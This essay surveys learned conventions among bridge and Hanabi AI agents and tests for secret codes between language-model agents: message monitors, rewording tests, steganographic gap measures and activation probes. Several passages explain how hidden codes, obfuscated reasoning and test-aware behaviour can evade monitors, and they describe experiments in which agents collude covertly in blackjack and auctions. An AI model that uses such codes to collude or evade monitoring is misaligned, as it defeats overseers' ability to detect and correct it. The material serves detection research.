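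The World Bridge Federation's *WBF Disciplinary Code* (2020) requires a standing committee of at least seven people to investigate alleged cheating. The federation can rely on the whole of a pattern of misconduct that extends across its own events and others. This makes it easier to test a suspicion from one tournament on data from the next.

Chess has gone further in relying on statistical evidence. The Ethics Commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, first considered such evidence in two cases of alleged computer-aided cheating, and its *Motivation* for those decisions described the evidence as decisive. FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) now include numerical thresholds. One of them, for cases without other evidence, corresponds to a result that would arise naturally about once in 3.5 million. If there is other evidence, officials can use a result 2.5 standard deviations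 above expectation as support, which an honest player would reach about once in 160 times.

Chess officials have an easier task because they can compare a player's moves with a computer's and don't have to identify a code between two people. A bridge federation could still set a threshold in advance, but it would also have to decide who classifies the cards, how to treat diagonal ones and which matches count as fresh. The arguments in Lausanne were mostly about those choices, and the odds would have met almost any threshold.

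## Programs that learn their own conventions in bridge and Hanabi

The arbitrators in Lausanne wanted proof that two players had arranged a code. Two copies of a program can develop a code without arranging it, because training rewards them for communicating successfully, whatever code they use. The code exists only in the programs' weights, so the developers may know no more about it than a new partner does.

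### How two copies settle on a code

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a program on the defenders' game of high and low cards, which pays 1 when the receiver reads the signal correctly. Let *p* be the chance that the sender uses the code in which high means "continue", and *q* the chance that the receiver reads the card that way. Each uses the opposite code the rest of the time, so their average score is

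*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

At first both choose at random and score 0.5. But *p* soon drifts by chance, say to 0.52. The receiver would now score 0.52 by always reading high as "continue" and 0.48 by always reading it as "stop", so training pushes *q* up. A higher *q* then leads training to raise *p*, and the two keep rising until both reach 1 and the pair scores 1 every time. If *p* had drifted to 0.48 instead, the pair would have ended up with the opposite code and the same perfect score.

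If a sender from one training run is paired with a receiver from another, they have the same code half the time and score 1, and otherwise they have opposite codes and score 0. Their average is 0.5, no better than ignoring the card. With ten meanings and ten signals, two randomly chosen codes agree on one meaning on average, so partners from separate runs would score only 0.1.

Researchers score agents in self-play, where copies that trained together play as partners, and in cross-play, where the partners come from separate training runs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) treat a large gap between the two scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. The gap doesn't show what those conventions are.

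### Bridge bidders with and without human conventions

Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a bidding program without any human conventions. It saw only the raw cards and the bids so far, and the opponents always passed. On average its contracts were 2.70 IMPs worse than the best available. The figure for WBridge5, a champion program that uses human conventions, was 3.00. The learned opening bids looked nothing like the usual ones:

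| Opening bid | Learned meaning | Standard American meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One diamond | 10+ points, 5+ hearts | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds |
| One heart | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 12+ points, 5+ hearts |
| One spade | 16+ points, balanced hand | 12+ points, 5+ spades |
| One no-trump | 12+ points, 6+ diamonds | 15–17 points, balanced hand |

Later programs differed in how much they learned from people. Rong, Qin and An (2019), in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a program first on expert games and then by self-play. According to *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), another team was the first to claim a strong bidder that learned entirely from self-play. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, looked for improvements to both partners' rules at once, because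 a partner who changes a code alone usually makes the results worse.

Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, started from a human system instead. Their network first learned to imitate WBridge5, which was playing a simple Standard American system, and it predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls on new deals. They then improved the network through search and further training. One version trained with a copy of itself as partner, and the other with the model of WBridge5. The table gives their results in IMPs per deal, measured against what WBridge5 would have scored:

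| Partner during training | Playing with its own copy | Playing with WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | +0.85 | +0.12 |
| Model of WBridge5 | +0.56 | +0.48 |

Training the program with a copy of itself raised the pair's score by about 0.3 IMPs, but lowered the program's score with WBridge5 as its partner by nearly 0.4. Even so, it was at least as good a partner for WBridge5 as another WBridge5. Starting from a known bidding system seems to have stopped it from inventing a radically different one.

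Earlier programs that learned to bid had beaten WBridge5 by 0.20 to 0.63 IMPs per deal. Lockhart and colleagues point out that these programs may have gained partly by confusing WBridge5 with unexpected conventions, which would be illegal in real bridge. They acknowledge that their own work, like the earlier work, ignored the disclosure rules. To check that their program wasn't only exploiting its opponent, they looked at the roughly 20% of deals on which only one side bid. The program still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal when playing with a copy of itself.

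Bridge programs have had mixed results since then. Fortune (2022) reported that a program from the French firm NukkAI had outscored top human players in Paris, although the humans and the program each played against other computers. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested automatically discovered algorithms against WBridge5. The better of two groups won only 10% to 16% of deals on average, and some of its programs lost heavily by bidding far too high. These were general game-playing methods, so we can't infer from this result how well a current language model trained specifically for bridge would bid.

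### What computer bridge events require

Computer bridge events mostly avoid the problem by restricting what programs may play. The World Computer-Bridge Championship's *Allowable Systems and Conventions* lets developers enter the opponents' convention card into their program before a match. It calls for only limited explanations of individual bids, and it bars non-standard systems that opponents would need to do extensive programming to handle.

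It also bars artificial opening bids at the one level. Yeh and Lin's program opens one diamond to show hearts, so it would be illegal however well its developers explained it.

The event wouldn't show whether a program can cooperate with a different partner. Each entry plays as four identical bots, so a program's partner is always a copy of itself.

### Disclosing a learned bid by sampling

A learned bidder could do much better than a limited explanation, because anyone with a copy can ask it what it would bid on any hand. To find out what a bid means:

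1. Deal a large number of random hands.
2. Run the program on each deal and keep those on which it makes the bid. Later in an auction, the other players must also make the calls they actually made.
3. Summarise the strength and suit lengths of the hands that remain.

If the program makes a certain opening bid on one hand in 50, then 50,000 random hands will provide about 1,000 examples. Later bids require more deals. If an auction contains four calls and each has a one in ten chance, only one deal in 10,000 will fit them all, so 1,000 examples would take about 10 million deals. Lockhart and colleagues used a similar method to choose bids. Their program generated up to 100,000 possible deals, filtered them by how likely the players were to have made the actual calls, and ignored the results if too few deals survived.

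Sampling can uncover habits that nobody has noticed. If a program bluffed on a quarter of its one-spade openings, like the player in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 of those openings would include about 250 bluffs. But the developer must sample the program exactly as it plays, including any search it does before bidding, and that search could make sampling slow.

A summary can still mislead. Suppose sampling produces these 1,000 hands for an invented opening bid:

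| | 5–9 points | 15–19 points |
|---|---|---|
| Six hearts | 450 | 50 |
| Six spades | 50 | 450 |

A convention card might say "5–9 or 15–19 points, six hearts or six spades, all equally common". This is true of strength and suit separately, but it omits the connection between them. Suppose the bidder plays two aces and a king, which total 11 points and so rule out the weaker range. Someone who has seen the table then knows that there is a 90% chance of six spades, while someone who has seen only the card would say 50%.

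To measure the loss, we can ask the trained partner and an opponent who has the summary to each give probabilities for the four types of hand. We score each player by −log₂ of the probability they gave to the actual type, so a lower score is better. The opponent gives 25% to every type and always scores 2 bits. If the partner has learned the true frequencies, they give 45% to each common type and 5% to each rare one, which scores 1.15 bits on nine hands in ten and 4.32 bits on the tenth. That averages 1.47 bits, so the summary has lost 0.53 bits.

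The test is fair only if both predictors see the same cards. Otherwise the partner might do better because of their own hand, which they have no duty to disclose. The tester should therefore give an outsider the partner's cards and the summary, then compare the outsider's predictions with the partner's over many new deals. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) makes a similar comparison in the card game Hanabi. It tests how well models predict hidden cards when an unfamiliar agent is playing, and compares them with a model trained on that agent.

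A regulator could set a maximum loss and leave the wording to the developer. Opposing programs could also receive all 1,000 sampled hands instead of a summary, though people couldn't take in that many at the table.

Sampling shows what the bidder does, which might include habits that its partner has never learned to use. Disclosing those habits would go further than Law 40 requires, because the law covers what the partners know. Yeh and Lin showed one way to examine the partner's knowledge. They added outputs to their network that estimated the other player's strength and suit lengths, with little effect on bidding quality. In one example, the player had five spades and 5 points, and the estimates were 5.1 and 5.0. In another, the player had five diamonds and the estimate was 3.0.

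### Hanabi and partners who have never met

Much of the research on preventing private codes uses Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. Players try to build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

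The literal meaning of a colour hint is only that certain cards are, for instance, green. If partners give colour hints only when a card is ready to play, then "green" also means "play this". Different training runs can produce different extra meanings.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent gave a hint of a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

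Language models have not shown the same collapse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models and found that two different models playing together scored between what each scored with its own copies. This may be because they all learned from similar human writing. The best models averaged about 15 points, less than experienced people score, but many of them dated from 2025 and current models are much more capable.

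### Other-play

Other-play prevents an agent from relying on arbitrary labels by changing its partner's labels at random during training. In Hanabi, swapping colours makes no difference to the rules, so what one agent sees as red its partner might see as blue. There are 120 ways to relabel five colours. The agents learn to maximise

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two partners' policies (their rules for choosing actions), *φ* is a random relabelling, *J* is their average score, and E means the average over all the relabellings. Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂), which lets the pair benefit from any code it happens to find.

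Other-play can't help in the game with a high and a low card, because half the relabellings swap the two signals, so both codes average 0.5. It can only help when some option doesn't depend on the labels. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever from the first nine, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and usually fail with a stranger. Other-play agents choose the tenth, because it is the only lever that a stranger can identify. They score 0.1 less with their own partner than self-play agents do, but they also score 0.9 with any agent trained in the same way.

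In Hanabi, the researchers also tried an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. This task encouraged the agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
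| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved agents' scores with unfamiliar partners while barely lowering their self-play scores, though the extra task alone improved scores with unfamiliar partners even more. In a small test, 20 people who knew the game averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained using both methods and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Relabelling colours stops an agent from giving red and blue different secret meanings, but the agent can still give all colour hints the same secret meaning. One agent in the study used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Its developers had told it that colours were interchangeable, but this didn't prevent the code because the code didn't depend on which colour was which. Developers also have to identify the interchangeable labels, which is much harder for English than for coloured cards.

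Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found another weakness in other-play, which is that it can have several incompatible best solutions and doesn't consistently choose between them. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule would solve the formal problem. But this research is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem didn't capture the real aim.

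Cross-play tests could also be too easy if all the agents come from one team's code. Wolski and colleagues checked this in another cooperative game, Yokai. They tested 22 versions of an other-play program that differed in technical details, and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. The small difference is reassuring about other-play, but the study didn't cover other training methods, and one team wrote all the versions.

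### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning goes further by controlling how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent as if a fixed, known policy *π*₀ had chosen every past action, while the new policy *π*₁ will choose every future one. The agent values a position with history *h* as

*V*(*h*) = E[future score under *π*₁ | *h*, past actions chosen by *π*₀].

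At the first level, *π*₀ acts at random. A random partner doesn't choose hints for a reason, so the agent learns nothing from the choice of hint. It still learns what the hint literally reveals, because a card identified as green is green even if the hint was chosen at random.

The researchers illustrate this with a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess wins 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

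Self-play pairs use the light as a code and score 10. When Alice and Bob come from different training runs, they score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess would then be worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5 instead. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from showing Bob the pet, so she shows him the pet. The pair scores 5 whether or not they trained together, which is half of what self-play pairs score with their code.

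In theory, everyone who starts from the same *π*₀ is guaranteed to reach the same *π*₁. Once *π*₀ is fixed, there is only one correct way to interpret earlier moves. An agent making the last move therefore has a single best rule for choosing it (equally good actions get equal probability). That rule determines the best rule for the move before, and so on back to the start.

Training can then repeat with the first-level policy as the new *π*₀. A second-level agent expects its partner to share useful facts and can draw conclusions from the partner's choices. Conventions reappear, but in an order that another developer can reproduce. The last column below shows scores when the partner is an agent that imitates human players.

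| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitator of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Hanabi agents score about 3 points lower when they give up conventions altogether. By the fourth level the gap has almost vanished, and agents from separate runs still understand each other.

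The guarantee applies only to games in which players take turns, so developers have to put simultaneous moves in an artificial order. Training is also imperfect in practice. In the pet game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well. Giving an ordinary agent the literal meaning of each hint isn't enough to rule out conventions, because the agent could still build one on top of those meanings.

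It is also unclear what *π*₀ should be for agents that write English. A random Hanabi player gives legal hints with definite literal meanings, whereas a random writer produces gibberish. Developers could start from an ordinary language model, but the agents would inherit all of its habits of interpretation.

### Measuring the conventions that remain

In Hanabi, an outsider can detect that hints carry extra meaning without decoding them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate the exact chance that a played card will fail, using only the literal hints and the cards the player can see. In one example, eight unseen cards fit this information and three of them are playable, so the chance of failure is 5/8. If players in such positions rarely fail, they probably have information beyond the literal hints and visible cards.

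The "convention gap" is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one. It was 26.2 percentage points for human pairs. For agents trained by off-belief learning, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The researchers prove that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the player has no outside information and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

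A positive gap doesn't prove an agreement, because a partner who just tends to point out playable cards will also produce a positive gap. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a code either, since a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed will always score zero, whatever the partner is signalling.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, then looked for the rules behind the gap. At level 5, about 75% of it came from cards that agents played immediately after a colour hint. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 41% of these plays should have failed, but less than 1% did. The agents evidently took a colour hint to mean that the card was playable.

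When the researchers blocked that immediate response, the agents' average score fell by 2 points, but they often made the same plays a turn later, without any retraining. The researchers also blocked the eight types of play that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, probably because the agents could use the same information in other ways when only one type was blocked. A regulator who bans one convention at a time may therefore achieve little, as bridge officials found with side channels.

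The human players had a convention that the agents hardly used, in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play a different one. In the clearest cases, the play had a 70% chance of failing if the hints were taken literally, but the actual failure rate was 6%. The players' community publishes its conventions, so a large gap between these two rates can occur even when conventions are fully disclosed.

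### Asking the agent to explain itself

Bridge players must answer questions about their methods, and it would be useful if AI agents could too. A bidding network can't answer questions, so a developer would have to train another program to describe its methods. A language model can answer, but its answers may be inaccurate.

Some experiments by Ramesh and colleagues show why a model's sensible explanation of its moves might be wrong. In one, models had to write down their deductions about everyone's cards and the reasons for each move, and even the best ones didn't keep track reliably. In another, the researchers removed a list of what each card could be from Grok-3-mini's prompt. Its average score over ten games with the same deal rose from 14.5 to 15.4, a difference that could easily be luck. The model apparently made little use of the list, yet it could have cited the list in a plausible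 account of its moves.

Agents may also have reasons to hide what they are doing. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reviews research, mostly from 2025 and 2026, on monitors that read models' messages and written reasoning. It concludes that monitors can substantially improve security, but that hidden reasoning and deliberate obfuscation can defeat them.

None of this shows how often a model describes its own conventions accurately. In a game like bridge, we could test this by giving the model's explanation to an outsider and measuring how well it helps them predict hands. In the invented example, an agent might explain that its bid is "usually weak with hearts or strong with spades". An outsider who took "usually" to mean nine times in ten would predict as well as the trained partner. If the agent said "always", an outsider who believed it would assign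 zero probability to the one hand in ten that doesn't fit, and the penalty for that hand, −log₂ of zero, would be infinite. The test therefore penalizes a confident but false explanation more than a vague one.

An explanation that passes this test is sufficient disclosure, even if the agent has no real insight into itself. The main danger is that an agent could detect the test and bid differently in real games.

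### Whether outsiders can predict a learned convention

Schroeder de Witt doubts that outsiders can deal with learned conventions at all. The argument builds on a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives a program confidential data and wants to be sure it won't leak the data to the program's owner. The program might hide data in the exact amount of the customer's bill. If the customer can't remove such a channel, the usual advice is to limit how much information it can carry.

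That limit may not prevent serious harm if the program and its owner both know which fact matters most. One bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis. Restricting AI agents' messages has the same weakness, since two scheduling agents that can pass only six hidden bits per meeting could still answer six damaging yes-or-no questions. Limits on capacity work better if the harm requires a lot of data, if the sender isn't strategically choosing what to leak, or if the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same fact.

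Schroeder de Witt argues that outsiders generally can't predict or reproduce the conventions of learned agents. A cooperative task usually has many equally good conventions, and accidents of training determine which one the agents adopt. An outsider who can't rerun the training can check whether the agents' behaviour is one of the good solutions, or examine its broad statistics, but can't predict which convention they will adopt.

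The 12 self-play Hanabi agents were all trained the same way, but they averaged only 2.52 points when they played together. If an agent trained the same way can't guess another's conventions, an outsider who knows only the training method is unlikely to predict them in advance.

Off-belief learning is an exception because its results depend on a known starting policy, not on accidents of training. An outsider who knows that policy can train a separate agent and get nearly the same conventions. But developers would have to choose such a method, and it protects only against codes that arise during training, not ones that agents agree on later.

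The claim is also weaker when outsiders can see the agent's private information as well as its actions. Lockhart and colleagues' network learned to predict WBridge5's calls from records of its hands and bids, without access to its source code. This took 3.2 million training examples, and WBridge5 was easy to predict because it plays a published human system. A self-taught code might take more examples, but the same approach should work on any bidder that behaves consistently, and an overseer with a copy of the bidder can generate as many examples as needed.

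If different language models interpret hints in similar ways, as their Hanabi games in mixed teams suggest, an overseer's model may be able to decode a convention that two others have just invented. But the background they share could also help two agents settle on a code without discussing it.

Schroeder de Witt's argument therefore seems too pessimistic about bridge and Hanabi, if the overseer has the agents' private inputs and a copy of the agents to test. It is more convincing for agents that write English. A bridge official can deal random hands and summarise them by strength and suit length, but nobody has a comparable way to sample all the situations in which two agents might negotiate, or a short list of the features of their wording that could matter.

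## Tests for secret codes between language-model agents

An overseer can find evidence of a private code without being able to read it. The messages may look odd, the agent receiving them may react as no other agent would, or the agents' internal activity may differ from that of honest agents. Bridge officials have long studied players' signals and their partners' reactions, but they can't observe a player's thoughts.

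### Reading the messages

The simplest monitor is another language model that reads the agents' messages and judges whether they are colluding. It can catch agents that openly agree on a price, but not agents that use a perfect code, because their messages are statistically the same as innocent ones.

Denamganaï states this as a limit on a monitor's AUROC, a standard measure of how well it separates two groups, here collusive and honest conversations. If the monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two collusive conversations score 5 and 3 and two honest ones score 4 and 1, the collusive conversation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

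Let *ε* be the relative entropy between coded and innocent messages, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is 0 when they are identical. A monitor that reads only the messages can't have an AUROC above

0.5 + √(*ε*/2).

If *ε* is 0.02, the limit is 0.6. If the code is perfect, the limit is 0.5, however clever the monitor is.

The codes that agents invent for themselves may be far from perfect. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 40 simulated blackjack games in which four agents chatted at the table. In 20 of the games, two agents had privately made up their own code beforehand. One tracked which cards had gone and used small talk to tell the other when to bet heavily. The other 20 games were honest.

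| Monitor | Help it received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the cheating | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples from similar games | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the cheating | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
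| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from similar games | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes only after it had seen examples of the same kind of cheating, which an overseer will rarely have in advance. Without help it flagged every game, so its flags could not separate cheating from honest play. Its perfect result with examples shows that these codes left traces in the text, and a stronger model might find them with less help.

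### Rewording a message to see who reacts

Denamganaï's test looks at the partner instead. If a code is hidden in the wording of a message, rewording the message should change what the partner does, even if the meaning stays the same. It shouldn't change what an outsider does in the partner's seat. The test works like this:

1. Take a prompt that the partner actually received, including the speaker's message.
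2. Have another model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Run the partner several times on each version, and count how often it takes each action.
4. Do the same with an outsider. This is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
5. Subtract the change in the outsider's actions from the change in the partner's.

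Denamganaï measures each change by the total variation distance,

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* after the original message, *q*(*a*) is its probability after the reworded one, and the sum covers all the actions. The distance is 0 if rewording changes nothing and 1 if the listener never takes the same action after both versions.

Suppose a seller can either hold its price or lower it:

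| | Hold / lower after the original | Hold / lower after rewording | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 90% / 10% | 30% / 70% | 0.60 |
| Outsider | 55% / 45% | 50% / 50% | 0.05 |

The partner's distance is ½(|0.90 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.70|) = 0.60, and the outsider's is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The gap of 0.55 is strong evidence that the partner is using something in the wording that means nothing to the outsider.

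After the original message, the partner held its price 90% of the time and the outsider 55%. This difference doesn't count in the test because a bolder strategy or a different bonus could explain it, and neither would make the partner sensitive to wording.

The overseer has to estimate these probabilities from a few runs, and two small samples will differ by chance. A seller that holds or lowers its price at random would show an average distance of about 0.25 between two sets of five replies, even if the message were unchanged. Denamganaï therefore ran each listener twice on the original message and subtracted the distance between those two sets of replies.

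### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated double auction, in which sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids. Each market had three sellers and three buyers and lasted ten simulated hours. Each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. All the agents ran on the model DeepSeek v4-flash, but one seller's messages came from a script so that the researcher could vary their wording independently of their meaning.

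The experiment had five conditions, with ten markets each. In one, nobody colluded. In the other four, the scripted seller and a partner shared a bonus that depended on their combined profit. The first of these four had only the bonus. In the second, one of the pair also openly announced what it would do with its price, and in the third, the pair had a private code. In the fourth, the pair had the code and the scripted seller also announced an intention, which sometimes contradicted the code.

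The table shows the average gap over 40 sampled hours, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the results of a monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, that read every seller's messages and judged whether any sellers in the market were colluding.

| Condition | Gap | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
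| Shared bonus, stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, hours when the stated intention agreed | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code, hours when the stated intention disagreed | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 (same markets) |

Rewording changed the partner's actions much more than the outsider's whenever the pair had a code, and the gap was close to zero when it didn't. In an earlier run of the code condition, rewording changed the partner's actions by 0.62 on average and the outsider's by 0.00.

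The message monitor flagged innocent markets more often than markets with only a code, and it never named the colluding pair. A second version that read only the scripted seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. That answer was understandable even when the seller announced its intention, because one seller saying it will keep its price doesn't sound like an agreement.

In the nine false alarms, the monitor wrongly reported a secret pair, but it may still have detected a problem in the market. The unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices, although nobody had told them to collude, and a market regulator might well object to that.

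### How far to trust the gap

A gap of zero is reassuring only if the outsider responds to messages, and this one responded only slightly. When the scripted seller stated its intention, the outsider's actions differed by only 0.05 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10) from its average response to the other messages the seller could have sent. One reason is that the outsider raised its price in 89% of its replies to unaltered messages, which left little room for messages to change its actions.

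Denamganaï also classified each price relative to the listener's own usual price, which gives the outsider more room to react. With this classification, the gaps were 0.39 to 0.64 with a code and within about 0.05 of zero without one. So the main result doesn't seem to depend on how the prices were classified, though a more attentive outsider would have made a better test.

The rewording could also have changed the meaning by accident. A model judged that 94% of the later rewordings kept their meaning, but the same model had written them, and it had recognised only 13 of 16 pairs known to mean the same thing. More reassuringly, the gap stayed near zero when the partner had no code, even though the scripted remarks were of the same kind.

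The speaker in Denamganaï's experiment followed a script, so the results don't show whether an agent could use such a code without revealing it. The agents didn't know about the test, and colluding agents that expected it might behave differently. The test changes only the latest message, so it would miss a code that depended on earlier ones.

The test also cannot detect codes carried by a message's meaning, because they survive a faithful rewording. The partner and the outsider each act the same way after both versions, so the gap is zero.

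A fresh copy may also share a convention stored in the weights, which would shrink the gap. To check for this, Denamganaï proposes adding outsiders that run on another company's model. If the gap grew when one of these replaced the partner, it would suggest that copies of the original model shared a convention from training.

Two agents with a harmless shorthand could also produce a large gap, because rewording would destroy the shorthand, so a large gap doesn't establish that the agents did anything wrong. The pair that shared a bonus but had no code produced no gap, regardless of its effect on prices.

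### Measuring what each listener gains

A code carried by a message's meaning might still be detected by measuring how much the message helps the partner. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare a receiver that has the code with a "Sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. Each attempts a task with and without the message. The "steganographic gap" is how much the message improves the receiver's performance minus how much it improves the Sentinel's.

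For instance, if the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Three quarters of the receiver's gain was unavailable to the Sentinel. The measure doesn't require rewording the message, so it can in principle detect codes that survive rewording.

The overseer must choose a task on which the hidden information would help. For example, a message that secretly reveals a rival's budget won't improve answers to questions about delivery dates. The result also depends on the Sentinel's capability, because a less capable one might fail to benefit even from a plain message. Denamganaï adds that this gap measures what a receiver can extract when asked to, whereas the rewording test measures what the partner does in its own task.

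### How the test compares with fielding

English directors judge whether a partner has fielded a psyche by comparing the partner's choice with the choices of similar players. In Denamganaï's test, the outsider provides that comparison. The rewording test is fairer to unusual players because it compares each listener with itself. A timid bridge player who passes for innocent reasons can look guilty, but a timid agent will be timid after both versions of the message, so its distance will be zero.

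But a bid can't be reworded. Two hearts is the same call whoever makes it, and any secret meaning is attached to the bid itself. The director can use fielding to expose such an understanding without a second version of the bid. In this respect, fielding is closer to Anwar and colleagues' comparison.

Rewording an agent's message is better compared to changing a side channel in bridge, such as the direction of a card. If officials in the Fantoni–Nunes case could have replayed each deal with the card turned the other way, they would have seen whether the partner's next play changed. The league's statistics didn't cover this. Replaying suits language models better than people because a model run again from its saved prompt has no memory of the first run, while a player would remember the deal.

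### Looking at the agents' internal activity

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Rose and colleagues trained classifiers, or probes, to tell colluding agents from honest ones using these activations, which they recorded at the end of each agent's public messages. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum would tend to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.

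If an agent had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.6, its score would be 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Real scores are calculated the same way, with thousands of terms in the sum.

The researchers then used five methods to combine the agents' scores into one for the group. One takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so four agents scoring 3, 2, 0 and −1 would get 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. Two train another classifier on the whole group, and the last measures how similar the agents' activations are. No method was best in every case, as the researchers expected, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one stands out.

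The training scenarios were committee meetings in 17 fields, such as medical ethics and hiring. Four agents discussed two options and voted. In the collusive runs, two of them had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push the worse option. The researchers kept the 36 of 50 runs in which both colluding agents voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

For familiar scenarios, the researchers trained the classifiers on 16 fields and tested them on the seventeenth. They then tested the classifiers, without retraining, on the blackjack games and on six new kinds of task, including reviewing code, recommending shares and writing news. The table gives the AUROC of the best method for each model, with the average of all five methods in brackets.

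| Model | Committees | New tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 (0.87) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 (0.78) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 (0.75) | 1.00 (0.92) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.99 (0.71) |

Classifiers that were perfect on committees made many more mistakes on new tasks. The best-method figures also flatter them, since an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which will work. The method that scored 0.99 for GPT-OSS on blackjack scored 0.48 for Qwen3 on the new tasks, slightly worse than guessing. (GPT-OSS produced usable collusion in only three of the six new tasks, so its average covers fewer cases.)

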